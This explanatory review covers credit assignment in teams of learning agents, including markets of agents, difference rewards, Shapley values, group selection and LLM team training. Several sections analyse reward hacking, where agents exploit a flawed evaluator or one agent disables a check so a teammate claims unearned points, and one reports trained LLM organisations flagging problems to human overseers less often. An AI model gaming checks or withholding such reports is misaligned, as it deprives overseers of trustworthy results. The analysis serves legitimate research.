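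They tested this in a chain of states where five moves to the right earned a reward of 0.8. Without clones, the agents failed to find the best policy under any of three payment rules. With clones, they learned fastest when the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received exactly that amount. When the seller received the highest bid instead, bubbles appeared even with clones, and the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. The agents drew their bids at random from learned distributions, so a clone's bid often differed from the original's, and in practice the payment rule had to conserve credit directly.

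The method also worked on somewhat larger tasks. In a two-room maze, the society of agents learned faster than a single network choosing among the same trained skills, and it adapted much faster when the goal changed. The society's average reward was 0.933 out of 1 on a task that required moving and rotating images of digits until a classifier could recognise them. These societies had a fixed set of agents that learned how to bid, so the experiments give little evidence about what happens when profit also decides which agents get copied.

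### Markets made of language models

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) extend the idea in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, a short theoretical paper without experiments. They call systems like Hayek "deep markets" because one good, the right to act, passes through a series of owners. They propose a "wide market" that divides the state into many goods. Each agent buys only what it needs and changes only what it owns, so agents can specialise and work in parallel.

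The agents could be language models. In a deep market, each would bid for the right to add a step to a chain of reasoning, with human feedback providing the final reward. In a wide market, they could bid to read only part of the text, which might help identify more precisely the contributions that helped. Ownership is harder to enforce for information, because an agent that reads a passage to decide what it is worth already has it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest having a second model read the passage and make the bid, then deleting what it read.

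The outline also gives each new agent a starting allowance. If no existing agent pays for it, the allowance breaks conservation of money, just as the outside money that ruined cooperation in Hayek did. A practical version would probably need parents or investors to fund new agents, as in Hayek.

The paper describes other obstacles. Trying out many simple agents is less efficient than training by gradients, and matching buyers and sellers of many goods is often computationally intractable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that the field most needs precise theory, including conditions under which these markets converge on good policies. There is little basis yet for assuming that an economy of language models would be as cooperative as Hayek's best runs.

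### Failures that correct accounts allow

Collusion can hurt the group without breaking either rule. Suppose the world is worth 8 to both B and its clone, and their only rival bids 2. If both bid 8, the winner pays 8 and gains nothing. If the clone bids 0 instead, B wins, pays 2 and gains 6. When the seller, A, receives only what the buyer pays, it gets 2 for its work instead of 8 and may no longer cover its costs.

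This arrangement can last even without an agreement. The clone could win only by bidding more than 8, and it would then pay 8 and gain nothing. The equilibrium result does not rule this out, because it shows only that correct bidding is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Such a split should be less likely if the clone uses the same learned bidding rule as the original, as in Chang and colleagues' image task.

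Useful agents can also go bankrupt because the system rarely needs them. In Hayek, agents pay tax on the computation they use to bid, even when they lose the auction. With a tax of one millionth per instruction, an agent that executes 1,000 instructions per problem pays 0.001 each time. If it earns 1 once in every 2,000 problems, it pays 2 in tax for every 1 it earns and eventually disappears, even if no other agent can solve the problems it solves.

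Hayek4 avoids this kind of bankruptcy by removing agents that have been inactive for about 100 problems, but that rule can be just as harsh on agents that are rarely needed. An agent needed at random in one problem out of 200 has about a 61% chance of being idle for the next 100. A longer waiting period would protect such specialists but would also keep a larger number of useless agents in memory.

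Neither rule helps if the external reward is wrong. An agent that exploits a flaw in the evaluator brings in credit that the accounts record as real. It can then outbid agents that solve the task and pay more to the agents that set up the exploit. If a correct solution earns 10 and a false one earns 15, the agent that triggers the false reward can pay up to 15 for the step before it, and the agent that performs that step can pass most of this on. The market then strengthens a whole chain of agents that make the exploit possible, including some that never interact with the evaluator.

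## Teams with a shared reward: free riding and how to measure a contribution

In a market, a part earns what other parts pay for its work. Most teams of learning agents instead use a fixed rule to set each member's reward. Some of these rules reward members that contribute nothing, and others encourage members to take work from each other.

### Three ways to pay a team member

Suppose three agents each choose one of two sites, worth 10 and 6. The team collects the value of each visited site once, however many agents go there, so it can collect at most 16. The designers could reward the agents in three ways.

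- Own-score pay: each agent earns the value of the site it visits.
- Shared reward: each agent earns the team's whole result, G.
- Difference reward: agent i earns Dᵢ = G(team) − G(team without i).

| Agents at the 10-point site | Agents at the 6-point site | Team's result | Own-score pay | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 each | 10 each | 0 each |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 10, 10 and 6 | 16 each | 0, 0 and 6 |
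| 1 | 2 | 16 | 10, 6 and 6 | 16 each | 10, 0 and 0 |

When each agent is rewarded for its own score, all three choose the 10-point site and the team gets 10 points. If one agent moved to another site, the team's score would rise by 6, but that agent's own score would fall by 4.

With the difference reward, each of the three agents at the 10-point site earns 0, because the other two would have collected the 10 without it. An agent would earn 6 by moving, so one moves and the team gets 16. No agent can then gain by changing sites.

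The shared reward also encourages that move, since it raises every agent's reward from 10 to 16. But the redundant third agent still receives 16, which is free riding. If a program copies the agents with the highest rewards across many teams, it will copy this one ahead of an agent that single-handedly earned its team a reward of 10.

Rewarding each agent for its own score causes a similar problem in teams of language models. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) describe two agents that answer the same question and a router that picks one of the answers. The router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time, and a correct answer receives a reward of 1. If both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing, because the router would otherwise have picked agent 2's. Own-score reward still gives agent 1 an average of 0.8, all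 of which agent 2 would have received if agent 1 were absent. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that training on own-score reward is biased by exactly the reward that an agent takes from its competitors.

### Two requirements for a member's reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked how to choose members' rewards so that the whole collective does well. Their framework, also set out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, has two main requirements.

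A reward should be factored, meaning that an agent can never raise its own reward by lowering the team's result. More precisely, for any two actions a and a′ of agent i, and any fixed actions z₋ᵢ of the others,

gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) > gᵢ(a′, z₋ᵢ) exactly when G(a, z₋ᵢ) > G(a′, z₋ᵢ)

where gᵢ is the agent's reward. A shared reward is factored because gᵢ and G are the same. The difference reward is factored because G(team without i) doesn't depend on what agent i does, so a change in its action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Own-score pay fails, as the sites show.

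A reward should also be learnable, meaning that it responds mainly to the agent's own behaviour. Suppose that a team's result is the sum of n independent contributions that all vary equally. Each agent's action then explains 1/n of the variation in a shared reward, which is a third in a team of three but only 2% in a team of 50. An agent's reward can fall even when it does well, because others did badly. In this simple case, the difference reward subtracts all of the other agents' contributions.

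*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that rewards generally cannot be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent. In simulations with 50 agents, *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson, 2001) found that some non-factored rewards consistently outperformed factored ones because they were less noisy. A small misalignment may be worth accepting for a clearer signal, although a part could exploit it.

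Neither requirement was designed for copying. A factored reward correctly ranks one agent's actions, but it may not do the same for different agents. Wolpert and Lawson's version of the difference reward replaces the agent's action with a default instead of removing the agent. This version is factored whatever the default is. Suppose one agent visits the 10-point site and two visit the 6-point site. The lone agent earns 10 under removal, but 0 if the default is to visit the 10-point site. Both versions encourage the same choices, but only removal would lead a program to copy the agent that the team most needs.

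### How noise grows with the team

Ben-Gal and Tong compared a shared reward with an estimated difference reward in teams of small language models solving school maths problems. Before training, the updates for one of the roles were less noisy with the difference reward. Their noise was 0.41 times the noise with the shared reward for teams of three agents, 0.15 times for six and 0.09 times for nine.

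They then trained teams of nine in which identical copies of an agent learned from different rewards. They fixed their predictions in advance. The copy trained on the difference reward improved more than the one trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three learning rates tested, four of ten copies trained on the shared reward collapsed and ended well below the untrained model, while no copy trained on the difference reward did. In a separate experiment with three agents, the difference reward had no detectable advantage.

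Rewarding each agent for its own score worked almost as well as the difference reward. It did worse in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that could be chance. The router in this test chose answers at random, so no agent could take reward from another by making its own answer more likely to be chosen. The result therefore provides little evidence about teams whose members compete to be chosen.

In gradient-based training, the problem with a shared reward is therefore noise. On average, updates still point towards a better team result. They don't systematically push a redundant agent towards idleness, but they give it little useful information about how to contribute.

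### Relative overgeneralisation

A part's score can also mislead when the program tests it with many partners. Cooperative coevolution splits a solution into parts and evolves a separate population for each. To score a part, the program combines it with parts from the other populations. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003), Wiegand named one failure of these algorithms relative overgeneralisation. If the score is an average over partners, parts that do reasonably well with every partner can displace parts that do best with the right partner.

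*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered dangerous prey. They can catch it together, but a hunter who attacks alone gets hurt. While their partners still act at random, both hunters learn not to attack.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a game with the same structure. Both agents receive the payoff shown.

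| Agent's action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average with a random partner | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −6 | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| B | −6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The pair scores highest when both partners play A, but A has the lowest average score. It beats B and C only if the partner plays A more than two fifths of the time. Selection therefore makes A rarer in both populations, which lowers its average further. The search ends at 0, but would have ended at 3 without B and C. B and C meet both the copying test and the removal test even though every score was accurate.

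A difference reward does not solve this because the amount it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's action, so B still beats A by one point on average. The usual remedy is to score each piece by its best result with several partners. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, an anonymous draft, describes a proof that this finds the optimum if there is only one and the program tests every partner and selects by tournament. Testing enough randomly chosen partners instead makes failure as unlikely as one wants.

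In the game above, A's expected best result with two random partners is −1, which is worse than B's −0.67. With three partners, A leads by 0.33 to −0.22. But if only one partner in ten still plays A, it takes 11 partners to put A ahead, and each one requires another evaluation. A small, well-chosen archive of partners can reduce the number of evaluations.

Scoring by the best result makes free riding easier, because a piece that contributes nothing can score highly if at least one partner does all the work. It also favours lucky results when evaluations are noisy.

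The tendency towards safe pieces is sometimes useful. Wiegand and Potter point out in *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution* that it can produce team members that perform well, though not optimally, even when their teammates change. If an agent will work with unfamiliar partners after training, B may be the better choice.

### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Much of the training for teams of language models still uses a shared reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several methods that give every agent the same team reward, and notes that one of them does not directly address free riding.

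Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system called ReMA, in which one agent plans and monitors the solution to a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns and share weights but have different instructions, and they receive one reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent was often idle, returning blank text or just summarising what the planner had written.

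To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Training did not improve accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Accuracy was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems.

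Averages over seven maths benchmarks give a better picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of the underlying model.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Team trained with ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent trained alone | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Team trained with the proposed remedy | 58.43 | 62.49 |

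ReMA did improve the team on average, but training one agent alone worked better.

Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution to the update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both end in a correct answer, each turn in the shorter one counts three times as much. Blank replies tend to occur in short conversations, so training reinforces them. The researchers say the bias also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but their formula seems to do the opposite, because it also penalises each turn more heavily when a short conversation fails.

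The remedy removes this division and adds a reward for messages that influence the next message. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, the smaller team scored 42.58% with ReMA and 52.34% with the full remedy. It scored 45.31% without the reward for influence, so removing the division and allowing restarts account for less than a third of the gain. However, the reward for influence is risky because a misleading message can also have a strong influence.

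A shared reward does not always make team members idle. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations in which one lead agent hired up to eight specialists. All agents used the same weights and learned from one collective reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, average performance on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

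Sharing weights cannot explain why these organisations did better than ReMA, because ReMA's agents shared weights too. The time limit may have helped, because an organisation with idle members gets less done before the deadline. But Zarov and colleagues changed many things at once, so their experiments don't isolate the cause. The advantage of working as a team was also modest after accounting for computation, since a single agent allowed to produce as much text achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain.

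### Difference rewards for language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested a difference reward. In their teams, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the team's result minus the Solver's result when it works alone. The Thinker earns 0 if the team is right but the Solver would have been right alone, and it loses reward if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

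Under GRPO, a common training method, the difference reward beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, another maths benchmark, three models improved by 10 to 15 points and one lost 12.5. With a different training method, one model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with the difference reward than with a shared reward. The difference reward needed extra evaluations, so the comparison does not show which reward works better for the same amount of computation.

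*COSAC* (2026) gave separate credit to each of four small models answering science questions in turn. It had the best learning curves in every setting, but in one setting a rival method had a higher final reward, though the error bars overlapped. On current evidence, individual credit often helps teams of language models, but usually not by much.

Any mistake in G also carries over to a difference reward. Zarov and colleagues found in safety tests that the trained organisations still refused almost all harmful actions but reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three scenarios. They suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports. If so, dividing the same reward more accurately would not have helped.

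### Shapley values

In the site example, two agents at the 10-point site each earn a difference reward of 0, although the team would lose 10 points if both were removed. A program that discards every agent with no measured contribution will discard both. Removing one agent at a time and recalculating the rewards after each removal avoids this, because the remaining agent's reward rises to 10 once the other is gone.

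The opposite error occurs when parts depend on each other. If two agents must each turn a key for the team to earn 10, removing either agent reduces the reward to 0, so each has a difference reward of 10 and the credits add up to 20.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles both cases by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could form. For agent i in a team N of K agents, it is

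φᵢ = Σ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, |S| is the size of that group and v(S) is its result. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, this division gives equal members equal credit and irrelevant members nothing, and all credits add up to the total. The two agents at the 10-point site get 5 each, because each arrives before the other in half of all orders. The agent at the 6-point site gets 6. Each agent with a key gets 5.

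An exact calculation needs the result of every possible group of agents, so the computation grows quickly with team size. A team of K agents has 2ᴷ possible groups, which is 512 for nine agents and about a million for 20. Difference rewards need only one extra run per agent.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases its method for language-model teams on Shapley values, but it calls the full calculation intractable and instead measures how the result changes when one worker is removed. If two workers were redundant, removing either one would change nothing, so both would get zero from that part of the reward. The method also rewards every agent for a correct final answer. Its average score over four benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best method that used a shared reward. The share of workers that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

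Even exact Shapley values can give agents the wrong incentive. Suppose two agents choose between sites worth 10 and 4. If both visit the 10-point site, each gets 5. An agent that moved to the other site would get only 4, so both stay, and the team gets 10 instead of 14. A difference reward would give an agent 0 for staying and 4 for moving. Shapley values calculated by removing agents are therefore a fair way to divide a result the team has already earned, but they are not always factored.

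Ben-Gal and Tong describe a version that avoids this problem by averaging over the missing agents' usual actions instead of deleting those agents. The resulting credit gives the correct training direction on average, but computing it still requires estimates for many groups of agents.

### Estimating what the team would have done

Every difference reward depends on a result the team did not actually produce. In Li and colleagues' teams, the Solver can't be removed, because without it there is no answer. They therefore had to reward the Solver with a mixture of the team's result and the result it got working alone.

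If an agent can be removed, the simplest way to measure its contribution is to run the system again without it. This can take a lot of computation, and in a physical system it may be impossible to restore the same conditions. For systems with linear dynamics, Wolpert and Lawson found a way to calculate the effect of replacing an agent's first action from the observed outcome, without rerunning the system. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that language model agents that communicate through text leave a record of what each one read, so a program can restart the team from any recorded decision.

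Estimating the missing result from past data takes less computation but can add noise. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, one estimator divided by the router's probability of choosing each answer. As the router became more confident, some of these probabilities became very small, and the noise rose from 1.9 to 15.4 times that of a shared reward. A version without this division stayed less noisy than the shared reward.

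Ben-Gal and Tong prove that even with a wrong estimate of how the team would do without an agent, gradient training moves in the correct direction on average, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's own output. But the full error enters the agent's measured contribution. A program that copies the agents with the highest measured contributions can therefore favour an agent simply because the estimate of the team's result without it is too low.

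## Selecting whole groups instead of individuals

Group selection scores each team and keeps or discards it as a whole, so a member is copied only if its team does well. This avoids having to estimate how a team would have done without one of its members. If the team's score is the sum of its members' scores, a member that raises its own score by 1 while lowering its teammates' total score by 3 reduces the team's score by 2, which makes that member less likely to be copied.

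The program can copy whole teams. It can also move members of winning teams into new teams, but this breaks up combinations that worked. A third option is to copy only something that all members share, such as a reward function.

### Muir's caged hens

An early demonstration comes from poultry breeding. For many years, breeders selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (Ladley, Wilkinson and Young, 2011) describes how this produced aggressive birds whose high mortality undermined the gains in egg production.

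*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a different programme, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Hens with the same father shared a cage, and Muir selected or rejected each family as a group. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in single cages.

Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival doubled while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third, from 52% to 68%. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Muir suggests that such birds might no longer need their beaks trimmed, a common way to limit injuries from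 pecking.

These figures compare group-selected hens with unselected ones, so they show that group selection worked quickly, but not how much better it was than selecting individual hens in the same cages. Using families as groups also helped. Hens with the same father share many genes, so the cages differed from each other more than random groups would have, and a cage's record was a better guide to its hens' genes.

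### Internal rewards in Capture the Flag

DeepMind trained its Capture the Flag agents with two levels of optimisation. Each agent learned from its own internal reward, which assigned values to game events, and PBT tuned those values towards winning. The internal reward gave agents more frequent feedback than the result of a game.

A win counted for the whole team, so an agent could not improve its record by beating its own teammates. But PBT copied agents one at a time, so an agent with strong teammates could rise in the ranking without contributing much, at least until games with other teammates averaged out that advantage.

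*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used the same training framework for a harder problem, in which an agent's own interest conflicts with the group's.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Their two games each put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps, and each apple an agent collects adds 1 to its reward. In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in an aquifer away from the apple field. No apples grow at the start, so an agent has to leave the field and clean, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick everything quickly leave the group with less. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

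Each agent learns from the apples it collects plus an internal reward:

uᵢ = vᵀσ(Wᵀfᵢ + b)

Here fᵢ lists the recent rewards of all five agents, with agent i's own first, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. W, b and v are the parameters of a small "reward network", which evolves by selection. In the version that worked best, the record of each agent's recent rewards follows eₜ = 0.975eₜ₋₁ + rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The reward from an apple therefore loses half its weight in the record after about 27 steps.

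Fitness counts only apples and fines, not the internal reward. An agent therefore can't raise its fitness by giving itself a generous internal reward.

Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents and compared two ways of choosing which ones play together. Random matching draws five at random. Assortative matching ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups similar ones together.

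| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent, selected on its own return | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent, selected on its own return | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One per group, selected on the group's return | Random | Very high | Very high |

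The scores are totals for all five agents. In Harvest, a group scores 400 when every agent picks apples as fast as possible.

With random matching and separate reward networks, an agent that values other agents' apples will spend time cleaning while the others eat, so its own return falls and the program replaces it. Assortative matching fixes this by grouping cooperative agents together, but the program needs a reliable measure of cooperation. In Cleanup, the program counted cleaning steps. In Harvest, it treated a return below the group's average as a sign of cooperation, so an agent that was just bad at finding apples would also count as cooperative.

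Shared reward networks don't need such a measure. The networks form a separate population, and all five agents in a game share one. A reward network's fitness is the group's total return, while the fitness of each agent's policy, the network that chooses its actions, is still that agent's own return. A reward network that makes agents value each other's apples affects all five, and it spreads if their total return rises. Groups with shared reward networks did as well as those with assortative matching and as well as agents from earlier work with a hand-designed aversion to inequality.

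The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two parts of the network had large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex rule that kept agents from overexploiting the apples. A version that used the rewards agents expected instead of those they had received was less stable and usually did worse, probably because agents first had to learn to predict rewards well.

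Wang and colleagues point out that this is not standard multilevel selection, because the policies keep switching between reward networks. A policy does not share the fate of any one group. It is still copied based on the apples it collects itself, so a policy that cleans a little less than its teammates has an advantage. Presumably, training on the shared reward corrects such policies faster than selection can spread them. But learning rates also evolve based on individual returns, and an agent that learns slowly might respond less to the shared reward and keep eating while others clean. The experiments don't isolate this possibility. Every agent in them also knows the others' rewards exactly, and the researchers suggest adding noise or deception in future work.

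### Groups whose members are born and die

In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) also select something that group members share, but their agents reproduce and die during each trial. The agents are simulated foragers in groups of up to 50. A forager splits in two if its food store stays above 20 units for 40 time steps, and dies if the store stays below 2 units for the same period. Foragers within a group are not ranked against each other, because any that stay above the threshold can reproduce.

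Foragers graze when they move more slowly than the group's average, and when two overlap, food passes from the richer to the poorer. Each forager inherits its own set of neural connections, with mutations. All members of a group share the rest of the controller and the rule that generates mutations. An evolutionary search tuned these shared parts over 2,000 generations of 50 groups each. A group's score was the food its members grazed minus the energy they spent, plus a small bonus for long lives.

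The trained groups used both sources of food. Individual foragers switched between them during their lives, while the proportions in the group as a whole stayed roughly stable. Exchange increased over the generations even though it didn't directly count towards the group's score.

However, the rules of the simulation favour such a mixture. A forager's grazing income per step is 0.1 times the amount by which its movement falls below the group's average, or zero if it moves faster than average. If two foragers have movement values of 0 and 10, the average is 5 and the slower one gains 0.5. If both stand still or both move at 10, neither gains anything. A group can therefore graze only if some members move faster than others, and the fast ones rely on exchange to eat.

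Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested which shared parts mattered. When they replaced the evolved mutation rule with random noise, the group's intake was slightly lower before it levelled off. When they also replaced the shared controller with a random one, intake was close to zero. But they did not train controllers for individual success over a similar number of generations, so the results show that group selection can produce mixed roles, but not that it is necessary.

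This study is still far from a test on the systems people want to train. It has three training runs, and its foragers don't learn during their lives. ReMA and Avalon-M1, the language-model systems discussed earlier, train one set of weights on a whole team's result, but they improve those weights by gradient updates rather than by copying the better of many teams.

### Identical and mixed teams

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, independently varied two choices that designers often make together. Team members can be identical or different, and selection can use individual or team scores. They tested all four combinations on simulated robots that push tokens to one side of an arena, with 100 teams of ten robots evolving for 300 generations.

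A single robot could move a small token and earned 1 point for it. Moving a large token took at least two robots and earned 1 point for every robot on the team, including those that didn't help. One task had only small tokens, one had only large tokens, and one had six small and four large ones.

| Team members | Selection by | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
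| Identical | Individual score | Middle | Best | Best |
| Identical | Team score | Middle | Best | Best |
| Different | Individual score | Best | Lower | Lower, mostly small tokens |
| Different | Team score | Worst | Lower | Lower, mostly large tokens |

In the task with both large and small tokens, a large token is worth 10 points to the team and a small one is worth 1, so large tokens account for 40 of the 46 available points. But moving a large token never puts a robot ahead of its teammates, because every robot on the team receives the same point for it. Mixed teams selected on individual scores therefore evolved to collect most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones.

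When the robots in a team were identical, it made no significant difference whether individuals or teams were selected. The program chose parents with a probability proportional to their score, so the ten identical robots in a team had the same combined chance of being chosen as the team itself. Such a team has only one genome, so no genome can gain at another's expense within it.

Mixed teams succeeded on small tokens because each generation tested 1,000 different genomes, compared with 100 for identical teams. When Waibel and colleagues made these numbers equal, the advantage disappeared. Mixed teams selected on team scores still came last. The team's score was a poor guide to which genomes to keep, because good robots could be in bad teams and bad robots in good ones. This method also built new teams from members of different winning teams, so it did not preserve combinations that had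 worked.

Better credit assignment helped mixed teams too. In a version with only large tokens, the researchers equalised the number of genomes and gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a token, instead of 1 point to all ten. Individual selection then beat team selection in mixed teams, but it still did worse than either selection method did with identical robots, possibly because a robot in a mixed team must learn to coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation.

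Identical members therefore look like a good default for tasks that don't need specialists, and none of these did. But they don't guarantee that every member contributes, as the idle agent in ReMA shows.

### Slower search and free riders

The loss of efficiency in mixed teams is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each member adds an independent amount to its team's score, with standard deviation s across the population, and that copies inherit this amount exactly. With r again the fraction of the variance that lies between teams, team averages have a standard deviation of s√r, so one round of team selection raises the average contribution by

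i × s × √r

where i is the strength of selection, about 0.8 if the top half survives. Selecting individuals on accurate scores gives i × s.

In random teams of ten, r is 0.1, so team selection makes about a third as much progress per round. In teams of identical agents, r is 1 and progress isn't reduced, but the same number of agents tests only a tenth as many genomes. Muir's families lie between these two cases.

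Team selection also lets free riders survive. If teams of ten are formed at random and the top half of teams survive, a member whose contribution is one standard deviation below average survives 37% of the time, whereas it would never survive selection on accurate individual scores. Similarly, a member one standard deviation above average is eliminated 37% of the time.

Having fewer units makes it easier for one lineage to take over. If 32 PBT agents form eight teams of four and the best two teams replace the worst two each round, a team that always ranks first fills the population in four rounds, compared with six for a single agent. Using more teams avoids this, but it requires more computation, as does measuring each group more carefully. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each new episode moved a network's measured fitness only a thousandth of the way toward the new result, and selection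 began only after four million steps so that fitness could be measured accurately.

The formula leaves out that members affect each other, which is the main reason for selecting groups. Individual selection may be faster, but in the task with both kinds of token, it moved mixed teams towards the small tokens.

### Games where each method does better

Ladley and colleagues compared individual and group selection across many kinds of interaction. They simulated 64 players in eight groups. Each player repeatedly played a two-person game with every other member of its group. Under individual selection, the program kept the best 32 players, bred 32 more from them and assigned everyone to groups at random. Under group selection, it copied the best four groups intact and formed four more from their members.

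Group selection produced a higher average score than individual selection in the prisoner's dilemma and in two versions of Chicken, a game in which each player would like to defect while the other cooperates. In one version, if one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 10 points and the cooperator earns 1, for a total of 11. If both cooperate, they earn 4 each. The high scorers depend on the players who earn 1, so a low score is not enough to identify a free rider. Individual selection removes these low scorers, and even the best individual scored higher under group selection.

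Part of this advantage may come from keeping groups together. Individual selection reshuffled the players every generation, while group selection left half the groups unchanged, so the experiment varied both the unit of selection and whether groups stayed together.

The researchers then tried 14,641 combinations of payoffs. Group selection did better over large regions of that range, including games like the prisoner's dilemma. Individual selection did better in a smaller region where a pair earns most by choosing different actions and both players benefit equally.

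Suppose that two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions and 0.5 each if they choose the same one. If each player in a group of eight plays every other player once per round, the group does best with four players on each action, for a total of 44. With five on one action and three on the other, the total is 43, only about 2% lower. But each of the three earns 6 and each of the five earns 5, a difference of 20%. Individual scores therefore give selection a much clearer signal to restore the balance. Because what is good for the player is also good for the group in this game, selecting on the group's total only weakens that signal.

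### Exploiting the group's score

Group selection doesn't correct a flawed evaluator. If one member of a team finds an exploit that greatly inflates the team's score, the program copies the whole team, including any members that contribute nothing.

A shared score can encourage exploits that individual selection would suppress. Suppose one agent can disable a check, which lowers its own score by 1 but lets a teammate claim 10 points it didn't earn. Selection on individual scores makes the first agent rarer, and the exploit becomes rarer too. Selection on the team's total copies both agents, because the exploit raises that total by 9.

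## Rules that remove the advantage of cheating inside a group

Selecting whole groups does not stop members from competing inside them. Organisms have the same problem, since each is a group of genes and cells, any of which might multiply at the expense of the rest. Frank ranks the suppression of such competition beside kin selection as a major force behind cooperation (*Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, 2003). When members have little opportunity to compete with their neighbours, they can do better only by making the group more productive.

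### Fair meiosis and equal copying

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair when each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching the next generation. Meiotic drive breaks this rule. Frank credits Leigh with first pointing out that when meiosis is fair, a gene can spread only by raising the animal's total number of offspring.

The counterpart in training is a copying quota. The program decides how many copies each group gets and divides them equally among its members. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, the share of contributors rose from 50% to 53.1% in one round but later fell towards zero. With a quota, each member of group A leaves 2.2 copies and each member of group B leaves 1.3. The share of contributors rises to 57.7% in the first round and then approaches 80%, the share in group A. It can't go higher because a quota also keeps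 good members from displacing bad ones in the same group.

A quota is easy to enforce when the program does the copying. Ladley and colleagues came close to testing one when they copied winning groups intact, but they also changed how often groups were reshuffled. Nobody seems to have tested a quota on its own. A quota also limits only copying, so team members that learn from individual rewards can still learn to take from each other between rounds of selection.

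### Recombination and regrouping

The t haplotype in mice carries the genes for a poison and its antidote on the same chromosome. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes normally exchange pieces, a process called recombination. If this separated the two genes, the poison would damage sperm that carried the poison gene without the antidote gene. *Ancient gene drives* notes that driving genes are often associated with low recombination. Low recombination helps the genes stay together, but it also lets harmful mutations build up around them.

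Random regrouping can break up a cheating partnership in a similar way. In the earlier example, team selection copied an agent that gave up 1 point to disable a check so that its teammate could claim 10 unearned points. If the program draws new pairs from 32 agents every round, the first agent is paired with this teammate only once every 31 rounds on average. Its teams then score about 0.68 points lower on average, so selection works against it. Regrouping stops working once more than a tenth of possible partners would exploit the disabled check.

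Regrouping also makes groups more alike. Random groups of ten have an r of about 0.1, which is too low for contributors to spread in the earlier example, so regrouping without a quota can do harm. Wang and colleagues' agents did not learn to clean when the program matched them at random and selected each on its own return. Genes avoid this problem because meiosis gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on. When nothing can gain copies inside a group, even small differences between groups favour contributors.

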